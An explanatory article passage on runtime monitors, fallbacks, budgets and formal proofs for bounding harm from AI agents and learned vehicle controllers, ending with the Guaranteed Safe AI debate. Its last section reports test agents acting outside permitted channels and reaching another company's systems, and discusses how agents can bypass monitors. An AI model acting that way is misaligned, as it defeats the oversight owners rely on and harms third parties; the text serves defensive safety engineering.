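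Some of the competition's problems involve sentence classifiers. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies them. The verifiers check only the small network, on ranges of those numbers. The winner settled all 1,080 problems, but the proofs don't cover the language model, and a rephrased sentence may produce numbers outside the ranges. Small verified networks could still be useful as filters in front of a larger model, as the problems' developers suggest. No problem described in the 2026 competition report involves a language model that writes text.

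### Proving the loop instead of the model

The program that carries out the model's tool calls is much easier to verify. Each pass through its loop handles one model reply and any tool calls in it. If the loop stops after five passes and sends at most one email per pass, the program can't send more than five emails, whatever the model writes.

As with the email counter, this static proof is easy because it assumes nothing about the text the model produces. It therefore doesn't show that the model would stop at five if the program let it continue.

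The bound depends on how many emails one pass can send. Many models can request several tool calls in one reply, and a tool may repeat a call that seems to have failed. If the program allows N passes, carries out at most k email calls per pass, and makes at most r attempts at each call, the assistant can send up to N × k × r emails. With 20 passes, three calls per pass and two attempts per call, that is 120 emails. An owner who wants a limit of five should therefore count emails directly, as the counter in front of the mail server does.

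Sub-agents can raise the total further if each one starts its own loop with a fresh limit, because the number of passes then depends on how many sub-agents the model creates. In that case, the proof also needs a limit on delegation, such as the conservation rule for shared budgets.

A loop limit can also guarantee that the run ends, provided that every pass ends. The program therefore needs a time limit on each model call and tool call, because a single call that never returns would stall the loop forever. With those limits, the owner can be certain that the assistant will stop, but not that it will have sent the announcement by then.

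## A learned vehicle controller with a safe fallback

Blocking a car's throttle command doesn't stop the car, so the monitor has to replace the command with a fallback, such as full braking, early enough for the fallback to work.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car still complies with the rule against hitting the wall, but in about 14 milliseconds it will break that rule whatever the controller does. Hobbs and colleagues call a state safe only if the system can keep obeying the rule from then on, given the limits of its brakes, engine and steering.

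### The braking rule

Let v be the car's speed and a its deceleration under full braking. Let d be the longest delay between a measurement that the monitor accepts and the moment when full braking could take effect. The distance the car needs has two parts:

1. During the delay, the car travels v·d.
2. Full braking then takes v/a seconds. The average speed in that time is v/2, so the car travels v/2 × v/a = v²/(2a).

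The monitor can safely let the policy keep control if

distance to the obstacle ≥ v·d + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², needs 2 + 40 = 42 metres to stop. At twice the speed it needs 4 + 160 = 164 metres.

Suppose the monitor measures the distance every 0.1 seconds and the brakes respond immediately. At 43 metres from a stationary obstacle, the car passes the check, so the monitor forwards the policy's command. At the next measurement the car is 41 metres away, so the monitor brakes. The car stops after 40 metres, one metre from the obstacle.

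If there is enough road when the car starts braking, there is enough until it stops, because the distance to the obstacle and the remaining braking distance, v²/(2a), both fall by v metres per second.

The calculation assumes that the car doesn't speed up during the delay. If the policy can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the car might reach 20.3 m/s before the brakes take effect, and the required distance rises to 43.2 metres. Requiring the car to stay two metres from every obstacle adds another two metres.

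### The Simplex architecture

The braking monitor is an example of the Simplex architecture. Control engineers had used Simplex for about 20 years by the time *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. The architecture has an unverified advanced controller, a simpler baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance. In the car, the learned policy is the advanced controller, full braking is the baseline, and the decision module switches according to the braking rule.

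According to Hobbs and colleagues, some designs return control to the policy as soon as the system is back in a safe state, while others wait for a separate release condition. Another approach is to adjust the policy's command as little as possible instead of switching controllers. If the policy requests full acceleration, for example, the monitor might allow only as much as the braking rule permits.

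A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback might be to fly in a circle over a clear area. The monitor simulates the fallback from the current position, using a model of the aircraft's motion. If the simulated path avoids every obstacle and reaches a circle that engineers have already shown to be safe, the aircraft can stay safe indefinitely, so the monitor only has to simulate the few seconds or minutes before the aircraft enters the circle.

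Like the email counter's limit, the Simplex guarantee holds for any policy, and even for a human pilot, so engineers don't need a new proof when they retrain the policy. But the proof depends on how the vehicle moves and what the fallback does. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from its model.

In some designs, even the fallback doesn't need a proof in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with runtime checks, which allows a neural network to act as the fallback. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16s and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Such a design still needs a model of the aircraft and a proof that the checks are correct.

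### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may try dangerous actions before it has learned to avoid them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh and colleagues use a monitor called a shield to prevent this. The shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the chosen action if it is unsafe. Software computes the shield from a simplified model of the environment. An action counts as safe only if it leaves a way to remain safe afterward.

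*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the method in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent must reach a goal without slipping into lava. Because slipping is random, the shield uses a threshold for the probability of reaching the lava. In the other, an opponent chases the agent, and the software computes the shield as if the opponent always makes the move that is worst for the agent. The software computes each shield once, before training begins, from a model it generates automatically. It can generate the model because each grid world is a program. For a car on a public road, engineers have to build the model from measurements and assumptions.

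A shield can also work when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports experiments in which shielded agents never violated the safety rule and learned faster than unshielded ones. Performance remained similar when the researchers gradually switched the shield off, but an agent without its shield no longer has the safety guarantee, even if it has learned to behave as though the shield were there.

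### Predicting a robot's path during operation

A monitor can take the policy into account. In their 2024 case study, Yang and colleagues repeatedly analysed a small neural network while it drove a simulated Turtlebot, a wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.22 m/s. They had trained the network on 100 demonstrations without obstacles, then placed random obstacles in its path.

The monitor predicted the region that the robot could reach over the next few steps under the network's control. If that region touched an obstacle, the monitor switched to a fallback that steered counterclockwise around the obstacle. The monitor continued to analyse the network and returned control to it when the predicted region was clear.

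When the monitor looked further ahead, the fallback controlled the robot for more of the drive, 27% with a lookahead of 10 steps and 32% with 30 steps. Judging by the times Yang and colleagues report, the whole drive took about 89 seconds with the longer lookahead, up from 78. Longer lookaheads also took more time to compute, so the monitor might not finish before its next check.

The case study shows that software can analyse a small network quickly enough to be useful during a drive. It doesn't show that the complete system is safe, because Yang and colleagues assumed that the fallback would always get around the obstacle safely. They also acknowledge that the fallback might leave the robot in a state from which the network can't recover.

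### Checking a learned certificate during operation

A safety certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state of a system. To prove that the system stays safe, it has to meet three conditions:

- The number is zero or more in every starting state.
- It is negative in every unsafe state.
- The system's motion never takes it from zero or above to below zero.

For the braking car, a suitable certificate is the distance to the obstacle minus v²/(2a). It is zero when the car has just enough room to stop and negative when a collision is unavoidable. If the car brakes fully as soon as the number reaches zero, the number stays at zero until the car stops.

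For more complicated systems, engineers can train a neural network to act as the certificate. Training doesn't ensure that the network meets the three conditions, so they still have to verify it. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a way to check the certificate only in the region where the system might go next, which can save a lot of work. For a system described by six numbers, a grid with 100 points per dimension has a trillion points, while a single path through that space might need only about 100.

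At each step, their monitor does the following:

1. It reads the current state of the system.
2. It computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed lookahead. This requires a model of the system's motion and the limits on its control inputs, but no information about the policy.
3. If the region contains no unsafe state, the system continues.
4. Otherwise, the monitor finds where the certificate equals zero and checks the conditions on the parts of that boundary inside the region. It divides the boundary into pieces on which the certificate network is linear, so each check is quick.
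5. If any check fails, it issues a warning and can trigger a fallback.

The monitor has to warn early enough for the fallback to work. If it observes the system every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds, the lookahead is 2ε + h seconds. One ε covers finishing the current check, and the other covers the wait until the next check finishes. If a car takes four seconds to stop and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the lookahead is 4.2 seconds.

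Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on one simulated system, a satellite that must stay within a designated region as it approaches another satellite. They ran the simulation 323 times from random starting states, with a control interval of 0.1 seconds. The table compares the monitor's results with those of a static verifier.

| Certificate network | Static verification | Runs with a warning, 4-second lookahead | Runs with a warning, 20-second lookahead |
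|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | Proved in 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 units | Proved in 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 units | No answer after two hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 units | Refuted in 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

The count of 164 is uncertain because the published numbers of runs with and without a warning for that network total only 306. The counts for the largest network add up correctly.

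A warning means that the certificate failed somewhere the satellite might have gone, but the satellite might still have stayed in its safe region. A longer lookahead covers more states, so it finds more faults in the certificate, including some that would never have affected the run. The results don't include the number of false alarms or show how well a fallback would have worked after a warning.

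The average check took less than 16 milliseconds in every configuration, well within the 0.1-second interval. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, and a low average doesn't rule out a few slow ones. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks may take longer near the certificate's boundary, where the fallback also has the least time to act.

### A probability instead of a certainty

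Engineers sometimes have many recordings of a system but no reliable model of it. Lindemann and colleagues train a neural network on such recordings to predict the rest of a run, then use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to determine how far to trust the predictions.

They tested the method on simulated F-16 flights, with the rule that the aircraft had to stay at or above 750 metres for the next two seconds. A network predicted the altitude from earlier readings. The researchers then took another 5,680 flights, called calibration runs, and calculated how much the network had overestimated the margin above 750 metres in each. They sorted these errors from smallest to largest and selected one as the safety allowance C. For k calibration runs and an accepted failure probability δ, the position of C in the sorted list is

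(k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up to a whole number

With 5,680 runs and δ = 0.05, C is the 5,397th smallest error. If the predicted margin for a new flight is greater than C, the flight will satisfy the rule with at least 95% probability. For example, if C were 30 metres, the monitor would accept a predicted low point of 790 metres but not one of 770 metres.

In 100 test flights, the monitor never accepted a flight that went on to break the rule. A similar test used two simulated self-driving cars and a rule limiting how far a car could drift from the centre of its lane. The monitor wrongly accepted one of 100 runs with the first controller and none with the second.

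The method assumes that each new run comes from the same probability distribution as the calibration runs. If the calibration drives were all in dry weather, the 95% figure doesn't apply on ice. A retrained policy may also drive differently, so engineers would have to collect new calibration runs after each update. With Simplex, they can change the policy without repeating the proof.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all runs. If a tenth of drives are on ice, the monitor could be right in every dry drive and only half of the icy ones, and still reach 95% overall. The figure also applies to a single check at a fixed time, so an operator who repeats the check throughout a drive can't assume a 95% chance that every result is correct.

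### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used a fallback of this kind on F-16s since 2014. When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts that an aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a tight turn over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues report that his F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, so each second of delay meant losing at least 900 feet. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

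The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to crashes in which the pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. It helped develop the system and doesn't explain there how it calculated the 98%. The rescues are still strong evidence that a simple fallback can work in service. The F-35 has used the system since 2019, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes work to expand and upgrade it on the F-16.

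According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. It overrides human pilots, so its record doesn't show how often a learned controller would need overriding. Trained pilots rarely fly towards the ground by mistake, but a learned policy might regularly fly close to the limit if its training rewarded shorter routes.

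Auto GCAS is designed to pull up later than a human pilot normally would. This keeps it from interrupting low-level flights that the pilot has under control, but leaves less room for error in its prediction.

### The aviation standard

Engineers who want to use a learned controller in an unmanned aircraft can follow *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), which the standards organisation ASTM published in 2021. It replaced a 2017 edition, and ASTM lists it as active. Its appendices cover a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts an aircraft's flight control.

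The standard applies the Simplex design to any component that hasn't gone through the usual aviation checks. It adds an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor or the fallback uses it. Designers also have to set an inner limit, which activates the fallback when crossed, and an outer limit, beyond which the whole system has failed. The gap between the limits gives the fallback room to act before the system fails.

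Several requirements address the timing and scope of the guarantee:

- Designers must measure and account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.
- They must determine where the monitor can detect a problem and where the fallback can correct it, and use the system only where both are possible.
- They must ensure that the system detects and handles failures of its own safety components.

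The second requirement can set a speed limit. Suppose a car's sensors detect obstacles up to 80 metres away. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car can stop within 80 metres only if its speed is at most about 27.8 m/s, or 100 km/h. Above that speed, the car can't stop in time for an obstacle that has just come into range, even if the brakes work perfectly and the monitor switches immediately.

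F3269-21 recommends that designers specify an acceptable rate of false alarms for their own aircraft, but it doesn't set a maximum. It also recommends preventing rapid switching back and forth between the controller and the fallback, and advises against using a fallback to compensate for a poorly designed controller. A manufacturer can therefore follow the standard and still produce an aircraft whose fallback activates too often to be practical.

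### Wrong models and sensor errors

A monitor can apply its rule correctly and still allow a crash if one number in its model is wrong. In the braking calculation, suppose the monitor's model uses a deceleration of 5 m/s², but the road is wet and the car can manage only 2.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car needs 82 metres to stop. If the monitor lets it get within 42 metres of an obstacle before intervening, the car will hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

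A designer can avoid this by always assuming the worst road conditions, but the monitor would then brake at 82 metres even on dry roads, where 42 metres is enough. Measuring the road's grip would reduce these unnecessary interventions, but the guarantee would also depend on that measurement.

Measurement errors in distance and speed also require a margin. If the measured distance could be two metres too high and the measured speed 0.5 m/s too low, a car measured at 20 m/s needs a measured distance of about 46 metres instead of 42. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) describes a monitor that continuously computes upper and lower bounds on the true state from the available measurements. Designing the monitor generally requires the neural network's weights, but not if the network receives only the measurements, because the monitor then has the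 same inputs.

Simple data checks catch only some errors. The input manager in the ASTM standard can reject a compass heading of 400 degrees because headings run from 0 to 360. A heading of 90 degrees would pass that check even if the true heading were 120, so the standard also requires comparing the data with other measurements or with the aircraft's expected motion.

Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain map, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* explains. If the map omits a ridge or GPS gives the wrong position, the system may predict a clear path when the aircraft is about to crash.

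### Switching too late

An underestimated delay has a similar effect to weak brakes. If braking takes effect after 0.5 seconds instead of the assumed 0.1, a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres before it starts to slow. It needs 50 metres in total to stop, so if the monitor triggers braking only 42 metres from an obstacle, the car will hit it at about 9 m/s. The delay estimate has to include every stage, such as processing the camera image, running the safety check and building pressure in the brakes.

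A monitor can also miss a collision that would happen between two predicted positions. If it predicts a car's position every 0.5 seconds, the positions are ten metres apart at 20 m/s, and a pedestrian might be standing between them. Hobbs and colleagues consider such sampling sufficient for most practical purposes but point out it doesn't strictly prove safety. A designer can use shorter time steps or leave a margin large enough to cover the gaps.

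### When the fallback is dangerous

The braking rule covers only the obstacle ahead. If another car is following 15 metres behind, also at 20 m/s, and its driver takes one second to react, that car travels 20 metres before it starts to slow down. It then hits the first car even if both brake equally hard, so the braking that the monitor triggers to avoid the obstacle causes a rear-end collision.

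Braking at 2.5 m/s² would give the driver behind enough time, but the front car would then need 82 metres of clear road. To prevent both a front and a rear collision, the monitor has to detect the following car and start braking much earlier. If an obstacle first appears at 50 metres, the front car will be hit from behind if it brakes hard and will hit the obstacle if it brakes gently. The monitor then needs another fallback, such as changing lanes, and a separate proof that the other lane is clear.

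ASTM allows several fallbacks and suggests choosing the one with the lowest risk. If none of them is safe, this may reduce the harm, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. The monitor has to keep the car out of such situations, for example by limiting its speed whenever another vehicle follows too closely.

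## When a runtime limit can replace a static proof

An operator who relies on a runtime limit doesn't have to analyse the agent's policy, but has to trust something else, such as a usage record, a database or a set of brakes. The table compares the six cases.

| Case and rule | What engineers analyse | What they have to trust | Runs covered | At the limit | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
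| Token cap: one run stays within a total | The ledger | Quotes, usage records and the Gateway | Every run in which those hold | The Gateway refuses the call | 0.2% more tokens on ordinary tasks with Qwen, 1.4% fewer with DeepSeek (Chen and colleagues) |
| Shared budget: several agents stay within one cap | How the program reserves and divides money | Quotes, prices and locks or compiler checks | Every order in which the calls can happen | The program refuses the call | Reservations averaging 6.2 times the actual cost (Khan) |
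| Trading: orders stay within rate, size and position limits | Orders and running totals | The position of the check and its settings | Every run in which all orders pass the check | The system blocks the order or shuts down | FINRA gives no figure |
| Tool calls: no refund without an identity check | Calls and the shop's records | Records that stay correct until the refund takes effect | Every run in which all refunds pass the monitor | The monitor refuses, and the agent can try something else | 44% more time for Agent-C with Qwen3-32B |
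| ACAS Xu: no "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead | The network itself | The verifier and its arithmetic | Every input in the chosen range, one advisory at a time | Nothing, because the network never gives the advisory | About ten days of computing for 166 answers in 2017 |
| Vehicle: no collision with an obstacle | The vehicle's motion and the fallback | Sensors, brakes and timing | Every run that fits the model of motion | The fallback takes over | The fallback drove a simulated robot 27–32% of the time |

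The resources each method uses are measured in different units, so they don't show which method needs the least. Only the ACAS Xu guarantee comes from analyzing the policy, and engineers have to repeat the proof whenever they retrain the network. The other five guarantees still hold after retraining, but they fail if anything listed in the third column fails.

### From a limit on actions to a limit on harm

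A cap on actions limits how often something can go wrong, but not how much damage it does. To bound the damage, the owner needs two numbers. N is the largest number of actions the monitor can let through before a person reviews them. L is the most that any one permitted action can add to the total loss, whatever the agent did before it. The loss starts at zero and rises by at most L with each action, so

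worst loss ≤ N × L

If the agent can take several kinds of action, each kind has its own N and L, and the owner adds up the products.

L has to allow for earlier actions because two actions can cause harm together even if neither would alone. Suppose an agent sends a stranger two codes that together open a customer's account. Either code is useless without the other, so an owner who judged each message separately would set L to zero. But once the stranger has the first code, the second message can make the customer lose everything in the account, so L has to be at least the account's balance.

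A shop could limit its refund agent with a token bucket that allows a burst of five refunds and adds 20 permits an hour. The monitor rejects any refund above $50, and staff review the refunds after eight hours. By then the agent can have issued at most 5 + 20 × 8 = 165 refunds, so the worst loss is 165 × $50 = $8,250. This treats every refund as a mistake, so the actual loss would usually be smaller.

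The next table changes one setting at a time.

| Setting | Most refunds before review, at $50 unless stated | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 165 | $8,250 |
| A burst of one instead of five | 161 | $8,050 |
| Review after four hours | 85 | $4,250 |
| At most $25 per refund | 165, at $25 | $4,125 |
| An added cap of $2,000 a day | 40 | $2,000 |

If an agent issues $50 refunds as fast as it can, it reaches the daily cap after 40 refunds, which takes an hour and three-quarters. The monitor then blocks any further refunds.

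The cap has to cover any 24-hour period, because one that resets at midnight could allow $4,000 within the eight hours. If nobody reviews the refunds from 5 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday, the bucket alone allows 1,285 refunds, or $64,250. A rolling daily cap limits the loss over those 64 hours to $6,000.

A cap this tight will sometimes block refunds to honest customers, for instance after a product recall. It also doesn't ensure that any particular refund is justified. As *Agent libOS* puts it, a budget limits how much permitted work may run but doesn't authorise that work. The shop still needs rules on who may get a refund.

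### When one action can do unlimited damage

Suppose the refund agent can also write to customers, and the text it works from includes the password to the shop's payment system. A single message could give the password to a thief. Here N is one, but L has no known maximum, so they give no usable bound. Limiting the agent to one message a day instead of a hundred doesn't help, because the first message may contain the password.

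The owner has to reduce L instead. If the password opens only an account that holds $500 and can't be overdrawn, disclosing it costs at most $500 from that account. It is better still if the agent never receives the password, and the program that carries out refunds adds it after the monitor approves the request. Engineers then need to examine only that program to prove that it never passes the password to the model.

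An agent needs some secrets to do its job, such as a customer's address or medical details. In these cases, the owner can replace the eight-hour wait by having a person approve every message before it goes out. The protection then depends on that person's attention, and reviewing every message removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

### Five tests for a runtime limit

A runtime limit can replace a static proof of the same rule if it passes five tests.

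| Test | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The monitor can see a violation coming and prevent it | Trials with forbidden requests, none of which takes effect |
| Every relevant action passes through the monitor | A match between the monitor's log and an independent record, and determined but failed attempts to get around the monitor |
| No action costs more than its quote | The ratio of actual cost to quote for each past action, never above 1 |
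| The agent can stop safely at any point | Trials that stop the agent after each step and check what it leaves behind |
| The owner can bear the remaining loss | The bound N × L, calculated with the longest delay before a review |

Testing a runtime limit with requests it should block can reveal simple faults. An early version of *Concordat* let users set a dollar budget, but the code that ran the agents ignored the budget once it was spent. A single request over the limit would have revealed this.

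The shop can check mediation by comparing the monitor's log with its own bank statement. A refund that appears only on the statement must have bypassed the monitor. If the two match exactly, the agent hasn't bypassed the monitor so far, but a way around it may still exist.

Records of past costs have a similar limitation. If none of 3,000 calls exceeded its quote, the owner can be about 95% confident that fewer than one call in 1,000 will, provided future calls resemble past ones. An attacker may look for the rare calls that do exceed their quotes, so a maximum that the provider enforces is better evidence. Khan also has to assume that prices stay fixed during a session, which the owner can check against the provider's price list.

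Even with valid quotes, calls can exceed the budget if a reservation expires before its call ends. In *Pollard* (2026), a system for controlling and replaying agents' runs, each reservation expires after a set time so that a crashed process can't lock up the budget. Suppose the cap is 10,000 tokens and a call reserves 7,000, but the reservation expires while the call is still running. A second call can then reserve another 7,000, and together they can use 14,000. The exact guarantee in *Pollard* therefore applies only to calls that keep their reservation until settlement. An owner of such a system should count the calls that finish after their reservations expire.

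Whether stopping is safe depends on the task. A customer can usually wait for a refund. But if the monitor stops an exchange after the agent cancels the old order and before it places the new one, the customer has neither. The shop could solve this by treating both steps as one transaction. A vehicle needs a fallback, and measurements of its braking distance and delays in the conditions where it will drive.

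Calculations of the remaining loss should use the longest recorded delay before a review, not the average. If staff normally review refunds after eight hours but once took 64, the calculation should use 64, unless the monitor stops all refunds when a review is late.

If a test fails, the owner can often change the system so that it passes, as with the account that holds only $500. A runtime limit isn't enough if the owner can't make such a change, can't accept even an attempt to break the rule, or needs to know that the agent will finish its work. A static proof might help in these cases, but nobody can yet provide one for a large language model across all the text it might read. The owner can instead remove the agent's ability to take the dangerous action, or decide not to deploy the agent.

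### The case for stronger guarantees

Some researchers expect AI systems that could do far more damage than any owner could bear. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of such systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. It would come from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
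- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or with a bound on the probability of failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing can miss serious failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

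They note that without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what happens afterward. The refund agent needs almost no world model, because a refund can't pay out more than the amount in the request. For an AI that designs medicines, a verifier can't determine the worst possible outcome from the output alone. The harm bound has the same limitation, since L is itself a claim about the world.

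Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A proof may be very hard to find, but a simple program can check it, and even a superintelligent system can't prove something false. They want powerful hardware to run only software that comes with a proof of compliance. They expect this software would generally be conventional code that AI writes and proves correct, rather than a neural network.

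In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making AGI illegal unless it has at least quantitative safety bounds, and compares this to the rules for selling drugs. The comparison supports a weaker standard than proof, because drug companies establish safety with clinical trials.

### What critics and proponents disagree about

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, objects that a proof describes a simplified model, not the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) quotes his example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its onboard software design was correct, but they proved nothing about the landing or what a defective transistor might do. Dickson also asks how anyone could confirm that a machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring. He accepts that AI will get better at proving theorems, but thinks it is harder to write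 the models and specifications that the theorems are about.

Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies that a world model can be imprecise as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, one could guarantee that a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a whole body. Ammann concedes that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies, so a cautious proof can cause false refusals just as a monitor can.

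In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proofs about DNA would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

Omohundro replied to the talk in a comment on Ammann's post. He wrote that he and Tegmark had meant for a biosafety board to list the permitted DNA sequences and for the synthesis machine to refuse all others, not for software to work out which sequences are safe. That is a runtime limit on actions, and it needs no model of the human body. The 2024 paper, which Omohundro also co-wrote, is more ambitious, and one of its examples is an AI that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a set bound. Dickson's objection applies much more to that example than to the list.

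Proponents of static verification also plan to use runtime monitors. Tegmark and Omohundro say that a system can check proofs "in advance or in real time", and their "provable contracts" check each action before it happens. Dalrymple and colleagues include runtime verification among their methods, with a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong. They want a backup system to take over when it is, because some systems, such as a self-driving car, can't simply switch off.

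They also show why such a backup matters. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will comply in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. They therefore suggest deploying some systems for a limited period, then verifying them again or moving them to a safe state.

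A safety guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and a runtime monitor can check whether it still is. Hatfield-Dodds therefore goes too far in another comment on the post, which calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". A different commenter calls "guaranteed-safe AI" a misnomer if the approach only adds some imperfect layers of protection. That criticism is fair if a system's safety also depends on noticing an error in time and having a safe fallback.

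Hatfield-Dodds calls the weights of large models intractable to reason about, and Ammann largely agrees. Ammann instead wants guarantees relative to the world model, and recommends this approach for power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots. They still disagree about how much of the world engineers can model well enough to rely on.

Research up to 2026 doesn't settle when a runtime limit can replace a static proof. Verifiers can now solve every ACAS Xu problem, but proofs about language models still cover only parts of the models. Ray's theorem and BA-Agent's ledger, both from 2026, give useful guarantees about tool calls and token counts without predicting what happens in the world. They are therefore evidence for runtime limits, but not for the more ambitious proposals.

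### Agents that act outside the monitored channel

The proof for a blocking counter covers every policy as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor, but a capable agent may find a way to act that bypasses it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents under test in July 2026 acted outside the channels OpenAI had permitted and gained access to another company's systems.

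Whether mediation is complete therefore depends on how capable the policy is, even though the counter's arithmetic does not. A barrier that contained one model may not contain its replacement, so an owner who installs a new model can keep the counter but has to test the barrier again with an agent at least as capable as the new model. Months of ordinary work without an incident are weak evidence that the barrier holds, because the agent may have had no reason to look for a way around it.

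The harm bound has the same weakness, because N counts only the actions that the monitor lets through. If the refund agent obtained the shop's bank password, the $2,000 cap on the refund tool would not limit direct transfers from the account.

Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude bypassing the Gateway from their threat model. This suits the attacker they consider, who can manipulate only what the agent reads, but it would be a poor assumption about an agent that is good at finding security flaws.

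One remedy is a second limit that another organisation enforces. The shop could pay refunds from a separate bank account that holds $2,000 and has no overdraft. The agent would then have to get past the bank's controls as well as the shop's to take out more than $2,000. If each limit fails in one case in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail in one case in 10,000. But if the same stolen password gets the agent past both, the second limit adds no protection.

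OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists stricter network and access protections, several layers of defence and regular automated security tests among the company's remedies. OpenAI also plans to monitor the models' written reasoning and change how it trains them. These measures concern the policy itself, so OpenAI isn't relying on the barrier alone.

Static proof can also help with the barrier. The core of the operating system seL4 has a formal proof of its properties, which Tegmark and Omohundro say took "gargantuan" human effort. Like the counter's proof, it remains valid when the owner changes the model, but it depends on the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the chips' physical properties, so a shop with a verified barrier should still keep the bank password away from the agent.
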